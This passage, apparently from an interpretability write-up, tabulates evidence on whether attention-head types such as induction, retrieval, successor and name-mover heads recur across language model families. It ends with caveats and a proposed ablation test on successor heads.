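| A. Score | yes, in GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo and Llama-3 | yes, in Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen | yes, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2, but not in GPT-2 Large | yes for copying names, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3.1 |
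| B. Share | 2.9% and 2.3% in two Pythia models; 5% to 27% across families with a looser cut-off | 3% to 6% with one cut-off; a threefold difference with another | no result | no: about 6% in GPT-2 xl, under 0.3% in Llama-3.1 70B |
| C. Mechanism | shown in small attention-only models | no result | partly: similar output weights in three families, similar number features in Pythia and GPT-2 | partly: similar output weights, but no result for how the heads choose a name |
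| D. Causal role | similar for repeating random tokens; differs between Pythia and other models on tasks that involve meaning | similar on the needle test | studied in detail in one model only | similar within Pythia by direct effects; conflicting results across families |
| E. One-to-one | no result | only between versions of the same base model | no result | no result |

Some entries are weaker than they look. A "yes" in the first row depends on a different test for each type. The share for retrieval heads may include induction heads, and the share for name movers covers all heads that copy names. Matching scores like those of Bali and colleagues can't be used in the last row because they aren't broken down by head type.

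Successor heads are probably the easiest type to test further. Researchers could remove the best successor head from each of several models and check whether the four behaviors found in Pythia-1.4B's head weaken in similar proportions across the models. If they do, the models have more in common than the ability to map an item to its successor, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday".
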